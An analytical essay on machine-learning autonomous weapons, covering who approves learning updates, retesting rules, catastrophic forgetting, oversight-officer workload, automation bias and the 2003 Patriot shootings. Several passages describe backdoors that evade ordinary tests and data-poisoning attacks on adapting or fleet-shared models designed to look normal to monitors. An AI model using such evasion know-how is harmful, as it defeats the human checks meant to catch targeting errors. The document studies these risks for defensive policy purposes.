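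### Learning before, between and during missions

Who can approve such a change depends on when the learning takes place.

| When the parameters change | Who can approve the change | What testing still covers |
|---|---|---|
| In training that ends before the weapon enters service | The officials who accept the weapon into service | The version that will fly, in conditions like those of the tests |
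| In an update between missions | An authority that reviews the new version before anyone installs it | The new version, if testers have run it; earlier results describe only the old one |
| In online learning during a mission | At most, people who approved the learning process and its limits beforehand | The version at launch, and whatever later versions testers managed to simulate |

Machine learning is easiest to reconcile with command authority when training ends before use, because commanders then use the same software that was tested. G13 calls for technical and operational validation before a weapon enters service and throughout its life, so the committee did not treat the first approval as permanent.

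Updating software between missions can keep a person in charge if someone has the time and the duty to review the updates. *SAR-RAG* (2026) describes software that recognises vehicles in radar images by looking up similar examples in a stored collection. It proposes a process for continually adding new examples that includes a human verifier, but this safeguard is untested. Such software can start to recognise different things as its collection grows, even if its parameters stay the same, so an approval should cover the collection as well.

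During a mission, a person could in theory approve each change over a radio link. But if the software adjusts thousands of parameters every few seconds, the person has no basis for a decision. At most, commanders can authorise the learning in advance. They are then approving a range of possible versions of the weapon, and nobody has tested the version that selects the target.

In an opinion article republished by Homeland Security Newswire, the researcher Ayeza Areej considers a weapon that learns from battlefield data and then mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military target. Responsibility could be hard to assign among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. Because online learning changes the weapon's behaviour, each could argue that the version they dealt with would not have made this mistake. Areej points out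 that the drones reported near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia were not adapting to battlefield data, so this problem did not arise there.

### What worried the French committee

The committee started from the idea that people can trust a weapon only if its qualification and certification assure them that it does what its designers intended and nothing else. It named several ways machine learning undermines this assurance.

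The committee warned that without proper control over what a system learns during a mission, the system could behave in unexpected and unwanted ways outside the intended framework. The television van is an example. Because of this concern, the committee preferred off-line learning, which lets people keep control of the data and of changes to the system.

It also raised configuration management, which means keeping a reliable record of the software and parameters in each weapon. If weapons A, B and C start with identical software and learn separately for an hour, they end up with three different versions. Each may then explode, destroying the only copy of its parameters. Before its final dive, a weapon could transmit a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the parameters. But a fingerprint identifies a version only if somebody has a stored copy to compare it with. If the version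 is ten minutes old and nobody has stored a copy, the fingerprint shows only that something changed.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance on a related problem, AI that helps write code. Under the guidance, which took effect on 8 September 2026, software teams must record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. A person would therefore have to approve the change if an AI tool rewrote the line that sets A's minimum score, but the guidance would apparently not apply if online learning had the same effect by raising the score of every van.

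The committee's remaining worry about changing behaviour was a gap between what the weapon can do, how command intends to use it and what troops have trained for. Suppose soldiers learn in training that a weapon ignores parked vehicles with cold engines, so they think it is safe to launch near a car park. If an update then makes the weapon react to shape alone, soldiers who follow their training will put the car park at risk. An approved and tested update can still be dangerous if nobody tells the people who launch the weapon.

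The committee listed three ways to attack learning software: deception, tampering with training data, and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden reaction to a particular signal, built into the software by an attacker. The software behaves normally until that signal appears, so ordinary tests may miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the signal.

### The American duty to test again

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive is more concrete than G9, which calls only for clear conditions. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must also look for new operating states, which the directive defines as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order additional tests of each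 new or revised state.

The clause does not mention machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists it as one thing that could change a system's operating state and so require new tests. This is a natural reading for updates between missions. Read literally, though, the clause would amount to a ban on online learning, in which a weapon keeps learning during a mission, because a weapon in flight cannot return to the test range each time its parameters change. The word "appropriate" leaves room for a looser reading, under which officials test the learning process and its limits once, before launch. The directive does not settle which reading is right.

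A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can send it back to senior review, as can a change of intended targets. An update that changes millions of parameters but not the software's design might or might not count as substantial. The change in the weapon's false-alarm rate would be a better guide than the number of parameters changed.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms can take in new data quickly, and officials to verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It is hard to reprogram a weapon quickly and also test it thoroughly, because rare mistakes take many trials to detect.

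Suppose testers show an updated weapon 100 images of harmless vehicles and accept it if it makes at most one mistake. A version with an actual false-alarm rate of 4 per cent passes with a probability of 0.96^100 + 100 × 0.04 × 0.96^99, or about 9 per cent. A good version with a rate of 1 per cent fails about 26 per cent of the time. With 1,000 images and a limit of 20 mistakes, each of these errors happens less than once in a hundred tests. A computer can process 1,000 images quickly, but collecting images that resemble next week's battlefield takes much longer.

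The directive also requires monitoring after a weapon is fielded, to detect changes in its surroundings, data or use that call for more testing. A report by the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, gives some reason to doubt that this always happens. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

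Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has orders to rewrite the directive, so the retesting rule may change.

### What software forgets when it learns new radars

Software that learns something new can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) measured this in software that recognised types of radar signal, a task close to that of weapons A, B and C. The researchers work at Loughborough University and were funded through a hub that the British laboratory Dstl pays for. The experiment involved no weapon, and all the signals were synthetic, although one of the four datasets contained signals that had passed between real transmitters and receivers.

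The researchers divided 54 types of signal into ten groups and trained the software on one group after another. They compared 18 methods of limiting forgetting with two reference cases, one in which the software trained only on the newest group and one in which it trained on all the groups so far. The table gives results for a selection of methods when the software trained on each new signal only once, as it might if signals arrived too fast to store. The scores are averages over six runs.

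| How the software learned | Final F1 score | Average change on earlier groups by the end |
|---|---|---|
| From the newest group only | 21.2% | −47.3 points |
| With the parameters for earlier groups locked | 51.4% | +0.1 points |
| With a stored sample of old signals mixed in | 59.1% | −7.8 points |
| With the best of the 18 methods | 62.8% | −6.4 points |
| From all groups so far | 68.1% | +9.2 points |

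Training only on new data caused severe forgetting, and more training made it worse. Increasing the number of passes over each group from one to five raised the average loss on earlier groups from 47.3 to 60.9 points.

The best method, gradient episodic memory, keeps some old examples and uses them to check each update. Let g be the direction in which the new data would move the parameters, and gₖ the direction that would improve results on an earlier group k. The software accepts the update only if

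g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier group k.

If the product is negative, the update would make group k worse, so the software changes the update's direction to the nearest one that satisfies the condition. In this experiment the memory held 5,120 examples, about 1 per cent of the training data.

These scores come from the easier of two settings, in which someone tells the software which of the ten groups a signal belongs to. Nobody could tell weapon A this about a signal it has just detected. In the harder setting, where the software did not get this information, simply mixing in old signals closed only 46 to 55 per cent of the gap between the two reference cases, compared with 77 to 88 per cent in the easier setting.

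Online learning in combat would be harder still, because every new signal in the experiment came with the right label and no enemy interfered. Weapon A may attack the less important of two enemy radars if it can no longer tell them apart, but it may attack an airport if it can no longer recognize the airport's radar. The score doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, because it is an average that gives all 54 types of signal equal weight. The experiment is good evidence that learning one signal after another needs strong safeguards, but it doesn't show how often a weapon with such software would hit the wrong target.

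### Learning from objects nobody has labelled

Some software adapts during use without labels, a technique called test-time adaptation. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a widely used method, Tent, that adjusts the software to reduce the entropy of its answers. Entropy measures how undecided an answer is. If the software gives a probability p that an object is a radar, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

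Entropy falls from 0.97 at p = 0.60 to 0.47 at p = 0.90. The method rewards that change whether the object is a radar or a television van, because the formula doesn't include the object's true identity. This can work well when most of the software's first guesses are right, but when they are wrong, the software may become more confident in its mistakes.

Adaptation is a serious problem for a commander's minimum score. A commander might choose 0.80 because tests showed how often the software was wrong at that level. If adaptation then pushes all scores up, vans that used to score 0.60 may pass, and the error rate measured in the tests no longer applies at 0.80.

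An enemy can also supply the data that the software adapts to. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) explains that such software implicitly treats incoming data as trustworthy, so its behaviour depends on the sequence of data it has received. The paper's attack needs no access to the original training data and is designed to keep the software's other behaviour looking normal, which would make it hard for a monitoring system to detect. *FedPoisonTTP* cites earlier experiments in which a few corrupted samples substantially degraded the performance of adapting software on standard benchmarks.

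*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measured the errors that corrupted samples caused on other, untouched samples. An ordinary decoy makes weapon A misjudge the decoy itself, but if A is adapting, the decoy might also make it misjudge a lorry several kilometres away that the enemy never altered. All three works concern general classification software rather than military systems, so they show that the weakness exists but not how easily an enemy could exploit it in a real weapon, whose sensors, software and limits would differ.

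### When one weapon's update reaches the whole fleet

If weapon A learns to attack television vans but does not share what it learned, only one munition is dangerous. Armed forces may still want weapons to share what they learn, because the first one to meet a new radar could prepare all the others for it.

One way to share is to average the parameters. Suppose ten weapons each start by giving 0.20 points for a box-shaped body, and misleading data raises this value to 0.70 in one of them. The average is (9 × 0.20 + 0.70) ÷ 10 = 0.25. If all ten adopt it, a television van scores 0.75 and is still safe. If misleading data raises the value to 0.70 in two weapons, the average is (8 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.70) ÷ 10 = 0.30. The van then scores 0.80 with all ten weapons, including the eight that never received the misleading data.

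Designers could use the median, the middle value, which stays at 0.20 in both cases. But if the two weapons had learned something true about a new enemy radar, the median would discard that too. A computer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the two weapons made a valuable discovery or were deceived, so a person or an independent test has to decide.

A shared error is also harder to notice. When one weapon in ten behaves oddly, staff can compare it with the other nine, but after a common update all ten behave the same way. A partial update causes a different problem. If C is out of range and keeps the old version, the same order has one meaning for A and B and another for C, and the commander may not know which weapon has which version.

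A safer procedure is to let weapons report new observations but not install each other's parameters. Staff collect the observations, retrain the software, test the result, and load it into a few weapons before the rest. *FedPoisonTTP* examines corrupted inputs to models that adapt in use and share their updates, an arrangement this procedure avoids. The procedure causes a delay of perhaps a day, during which the other weapons cannot recognise the new radar. For munitions near a hospital, that delay is usually worth accepting.

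### What a frozen weapon gets wrong

A weapon that never learns can also become more dangerous, because its false-alarm rate depends on its surroundings as well as its parameters. If testers measured a rate of 1 per cent in open country and command sends weapon A to a city with many television vans, the rate might be 4 per cent even with the same parameters. Snow, smoke or a new sensor could have a similar effect.

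Enemies change their equipment and tactics too. Rabie and colleagues note that radars increasingly use adaptable signals, so software with a fixed list of types becomes outdated. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that finds targets in radar images, such software should cope with new kinds of target, unfamiliar conditions and different sensors, sometimes with very few labelled examples, and remain stable under jamming. Software that met all these requirements would have less need to learn during a mission, but the survey does not present them as already met.

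A defender of online learning could therefore argue that a ban preserves test results that no longer apply. If the enemy repaints its radars overnight, weapons that cannot learn may miss them, and friendly aircrews may die. The French committee accepted part of this argument. It did not want to rule out studying new tactical concepts during a battle, and it acknowledged that continuous online learning is possible.

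This is a good argument for frequent updates, but a weaker one for learning in flight. Weapon A's mission lasts an hour, and engineers can retrain the software between missions with labelled data and record the result. If conditions change during that hour, A can hold its fire and report that its surroundings no longer resemble those in its tests. The case for online learning is stronger for a vessel that spends weeks at sea without contact, or a defensive system under an attack that changes from minute to minute. Even then, much of the benefit may come from learning to navigate or filter out jamming. Neither by itself alters what the weapon may attack, although better filtering can change what the recognition software detects.

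### Limiting what learning can change

Freezing the parameters before launch is the simplest remedy. Staff can record one version, test it, and check its fingerprint when they load the weapon. For software like that in *SAR-RAG*, they must also freeze the collection of examples. Freezing prevents drift during the mission, but it doesn't correct faults already in the software or adapt it to changes in the surroundings. Somebody still has to decide where the tests remain valid.

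Designers could also let parameters change only a little. In the television van example, they might allow each value to move by at most 0.05. But if the antenna's points rise from 0.50 to 0.55 and the body's from 0.20 to 0.25, both changes are within the limit and the van scores exactly 0.80. With millions of parameters, small permitted changes can add up to a large change in behaviour. The experiment by Rabie and colleagues also suggests that strict limits can make it harder for the software to learn. Locking the parameters for earlier groups prevented forgetting almost completely, but the final score was more than 11 points below that of the best method, because the software had less capacity left for new signals.

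It is more effective to bound the behaviour directly. Weapon A could carry a frozen version of the recognition software alongside a learning version, and attack only when both classify an object as a radar. If F is the set of objects that the frozen version would accept and L the set that the learning version would accept, then

F ∩ L ⊆ F.

The learning version can only remove targets, so however badly it goes wrong, A can't attack anything that the frozen version would have rejected. In the example with 200 harmless vehicles, A can wrongly identify at most the same two as before the update. But A also can't attack a new kind of radar until people have approved a new frozen version, and an enemy who corrupts the learning version might make A ignore every radar. Failing to attack is the less harmful error for a loitering munition, but it could be fatal for a ship's defences.

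Designers can also keep some limits outside the learned software. An ordinary program needs only a position, a clock, a map and a counter to check the edge of the mapped area, the end of the hour, the distance from the hospital and the number of attacks. It can block an attack that would break these limits, provided that the learning software cannot alter it. The limits would then hold even if A came to classify every vehicle as a radar.

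They cannot fully enforce the limit on the type of target, because "attack only radars" depends on recognising a radar. An independent check can help. For example, A might attack only if a separate receiver also detects a signal from a fixed library of military radars. A television van would normally fail that check, even if its visual score were high. But A would again miss some lawful targets, including radars that have stopped transmitting and those whose new signals are not in the library.

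Restoring an earlier version helps when an update turns out badly, but only if somebody has kept the old version and its test results, and somebody or something notices the fault. A weapon without a communications link could test itself after each change on stored images with known answers, and return to the launch version if it made too many mistakes. This needs no new order if command approved the launch version and the conditions for returning to it. Staff should withdraw approval from old versions with known dangerous faults, because an automatic return could bring those faults back.

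A new version may need another legal review before anyone installs it. According to the Defense Ethics Committee, France requires this for a weapon in service when innovations contribute to "changing the functions in a manner that could challenge the previous legality opinion". An update that makes the software better at rejecting vans is unlikely to do that, but one that teaches it to recognise missile launchers might. The launcher update would also require new qualification tests under G18 if launchers were outside the weapon's field of employment. Even after the review and the tests, weapon A could attack a launcher only if its mission's framework included launchers.

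## Can people judge mission changes in the time available?

If the framework covers only radars, weapon A must request approval before it attacks the missile launcher, and someone in the chain of command must answer in time. G7 requires explicit validation however urgent the situation, but it doesn't specify how carefully anyone must examine the request. Officials often describe such approval as keeping a "human in the loop". DiNapoli (2026) objected in *The End of the Loop* that this phrase sets no threshold for how real the person's part in a decision must be. It covers both an officer who studies the launcher for a minute and one who presses "approve" without looking.

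### A reply that comes too late

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose weapon A is 40 seconds from the launcher when it sends a request to headquarters. The request takes 5 seconds to arrive, an officer needs 60 seconds to review it, and the reply takes 5 seconds to return. The officer uses the minute to verify the target, as the law requires, and to find out whether friendly troops are nearby. The exchange takes 70 seconds, so the reply would come 30 seconds too late.

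Weapon A can circle until the reply arrives, abort the attack and resume searching for radars, or attack without approval, which G7 forbids. Designers could make the weapon request approval earlier, but at 50 metres per second it covers 3.5 kilometres in 70 seconds, so it would have to recognise the launcher from at least that distance, where its image is less clear.

The officer's information also gets older during the wait. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 98 metres in 70 seconds, so somebody who was well clear of the launcher when the picture was taken could be next to it when the approval arrives. Weapon A therefore still needs to check for people just before it attacks.

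### Twenty requests at once

If twenty weapons send requests to the same officer at once, the first reply arrives after 70 seconds and the last after 5 + 20 × 60 + 5 = 1,210 seconds, or about 20 minutes. If every weapon is 40 seconds from its target, the officer has 30 seconds to review all twenty requests, or 1.5 seconds each. Extra officers would not help, because even one proper review takes longer than that. If the weapons can wait five minutes for an answer, each officer can complete four reviews in time, so five officers are enough.

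Requests will usually be more spread out, but delays build up well before an officer is fully occupied. Suppose each weapon sends a request at random, on average once every ten minutes, and each review takes s = 60 seconds. If ρ is the share of the officer's time that reviews take up, the average wait before a review begins is, by a standard formula from queueing theory,

W = ρ × s ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)).

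| Weapons per officer | Share of time spent on reviews | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 or more | All of it | Grows without limit |

An officer with nine weapons is idle for a tenth of the time, yet the average request waits four and a half minutes. Reviewing requests faster would shorten the queue. At 6 seconds per request, one officer could handle twenty weapons and be busy only 20 per cent of the time, but might be approving whatever the weapons proposed.

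### How readily people accept a machine's advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. The task was fairly similar to the officer's. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

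The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

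Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their count of 516 cadet trials is close to the number expected for *all* easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the count includes cadets who already agreed with the advice, many of these "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer.

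Skill at the task also matters. In practice rounds without a time limit, the public identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. People who are guessing may be right to follow a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that doesn't prove that West Point's training caused the difference.

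The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 compared with 4.6 per cent). That is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A weapon's request could mislead an officer in the same way if it included test results from an older software version.

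The experiment is some evidence that trained people can resist bad advice. However, the cadets judged one aircraft at a time in a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. It is unclear how they would treat a request that came after many others in a queue.

People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

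### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" despite the shootings. That may be fair, but 18 per cent of the engagements shot down friendly aircraft.

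Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents for the army. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders tried to add a human decision after the loss of the Tornado. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so somebody had to make them ready before they could fire.

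Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order in effect approved an attack. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18. Designers can guard against this by ensuring that an order to prepare a weapon never also releases it to attack.

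A Patriot missile can be aborted in flight, and an army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not done this. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. An officer may still be blamed for a machine's error even when the officer's approval is a formality.

More time alone would probably not have prevented the shootings. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that operators' training did not cover this. Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and crews practised fixed drills more than judgement. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. For weapon A, the officer who reviews the launcher request should therefore know which vehicles A tends to mistake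 for launchers.

### One person and a hundred robots

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, cites DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for the usual baseline of at least one operator per military drone. A person handling aircraft one at a time cannot choose routes, prevent collisions, assign objectives and restore lost links for all of them before the situation changes again.

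DARPA's OFFSET programme tested whether one person could supervise a large swarm. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" They measured the workload of two commanders during exercises at a US Army training site in November 2021. One commander at a time usually controlled the swarm of ground robots and drones, some of them simulated, through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, speech and other signals. It classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

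The commanders managed this because they chose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, instead of controlling each robot. Software could then pick suitable robots for it. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. Both commanders reported that their workload rose when they had to select individual vehicles themselves. In one busy minute, a commander issued fourteen tactics, or about one every four seconds.

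Changing the mission was harder than carrying it out as planned. One commander said the prepared mission plans involved a fairly low workload but could not really be amended during the exercise. To react to new information, the commanders had to issue new tactics. He felt "red lined" when he had to do this continually and could not trust the automatic selection of robots. During another period, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and he described the team as "flying blind". Officers who have to approve changes for weapons A, B and C would face both the heavy workload and the late information.

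OFFSET did not test whether a person can judge twenty proposed strikes. Both commanders had helped develop the system and knew it very well. Printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and explosives, and cameras could read them easily, so the commanders rarely had to wonder what an object was. Adams and colleagues expect video feeds would increase the workload and think less reliable recognition might too.

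### How many targets people approve in war

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which ones merit scarce munitions. The article raises the question of when exhausted staff begin to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer meaningfully check.

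Spread evenly over a week, 12,000 identifications come to one every 50 seconds. Five people working 40 hours each could spend a minute on every one, so the total alone doesn't prove that review has become a formality. But targets may arrive in bursts, and a difficult one may need more than a minute. The article gives no measured approval times, refusal rates or error rates, so its evidence that Ukrainian staff rubber-stamp targets is anecdotal at best.

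The same article claims that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues consider early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets from the Lavender system "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the speed of approval was not the main problem, and giving operators more time would not have changed the standard they applied.

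Kahn and colleagues report that, using the Maven targeting system, twenty people in a US Army corps matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison measures how quickly and accurately the unit could target, but not how often the twenty people caught a mistake by the software.

### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal would let commanders waive the rule if they notified Congress, and would exempt defences that must respond without delay.

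ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding continues to improve until about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A driver who takes over the wheel has to notice where the other cars are, but an officer may need more time to judge whether an object is a launcher, who is near it and whether command wants it destroyed.

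Five seconds is too short by ARI's own reasoning. ARI says the Patriot operator in the Tornado shooting had less than ten seconds, and argues that at ten seconds or less the distinction between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. ARI does call five seconds a lower bound, and accepts that operators also need training, displays that explain the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

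A five-second review would fit into the 40 seconds that weapon A has left. But if the officer needs 60 seconds to review the change properly, a legal minimum of five could make an inadequate review look sufficient. A badly designed system could also appear to meet the minimum by showing twenty requests on one screen for five seconds, which gives the officer only a quarter of a second for each. The rule should therefore guarantee separate time for each request. It should also treat silence as a refusal, so that an attack doesn't go ahead just because the officer didn't respond in time.

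### Fewer weapons or fewer requests

In the queueing example, giving an officer five weapons instead of nine cuts the average wait from four and a half minutes to 30 seconds. The right number depends on how often the weapons send requests and how difficult the requests are, so a single ratio of weapons to officers for all weapons would make little sense.

Sudden changes in the number of weapons matter as well. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight or more. The transfer itself may therefore cause mistakes if an officer with five weapons suddenly takes over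 eight more from a colleague. However, the study was small and tested only whether people could keep track of drones, not whether they could judge an attack.

Command can also reduce the number of urgent requests by pre-authorising classes of change before launch. For example, it might let a weapon that is already tracking a radar follow it for up to 500 metres along a road that staff have checked. Staff could spend an hour on that decision instead of a minute. As with any order given in advance, the class has to be narrow enough for one judgement to fit every case in it.

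Another remedy is to show officers only the requests that fall outside the initial framework. Suppose twenty weapons make 100 changes in an hour, and 90 of these are hand-overs or switches between approved radars, which the framework allows. At one minute per review, an officer would need 100 minutes to review all the changes but only 10 minutes to review the other ten. This fits G8, which requires validation only for missions outside the initial framework.

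However, the filter has a serious weakness because it relies on the software to classify targets correctly. If weapon A mistakes a television van for a radar, its software treats the attack as inside the framework, and the officer never sees a request. Kahn and colleagues use "error of omission" for a person's failure to act because the machine raised no alert. Their experiment could not measure such errors. Staff should therefore check a sample of the hidden changes for misclassified targets after each mission.

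Commanders also need to know whether their officers are checking requests before approving them, and the approval rate doesn't measure that. If 95 of 100 requests are sound, an officer who approves everything is right 95 times. In exercises, trainers could insert requests with a known fault, such as a church beside the launcher, and count how many the officers refuse. Repeating this with five, ten and twenty weapons would show at what number officers stop catching the faults. The faulty requests should be rare, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. The results would be a better basis for setting the number of weapons per officer than a fixed number of seconds.

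### When waiting loses the target

A commander could object that slow approval loses engagements, since the launcher may fire on friendly aircraft while an officer is still studying the situation. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who doubted in 2024 that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

The objection is convincing for defence against many incoming drones. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and argues that requiring approval could lead to more deaths during a mass attack. Even in such an attack, commanders have to know what else is flying, as the Patriot shootings showed.

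On the looser reading of G5, weapon A may attack approved radars without asking, so the objection applies only to attacks outside the framework. Aircrew could still die if slow validation causes some of these attacks to be missed. But a hurried approval that catches no mistakes is not a good solution, because it still delays the attack, does not protect people near the target, and makes an officer answerable for a choice the software made.

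If officers cannot review a kind of change in time, command should not give a weapon a mission that depends on such changes. It could send weapon A against radars only and assign launchers to a crewed aircraft, or to a munition whose operator watches a live picture throughout. These alternatives put aircrew at risk or require more operators, and a force short of both aircrew and operators may have to let some launchers escape. Command could also include launchers in the original framework if weapon A has qualified against them and staff judge such attacks acceptable in that area. The officer's 60-second review would then take place during planning, and weapon A would not need to send a request 40 seconds before reaching the launcher.
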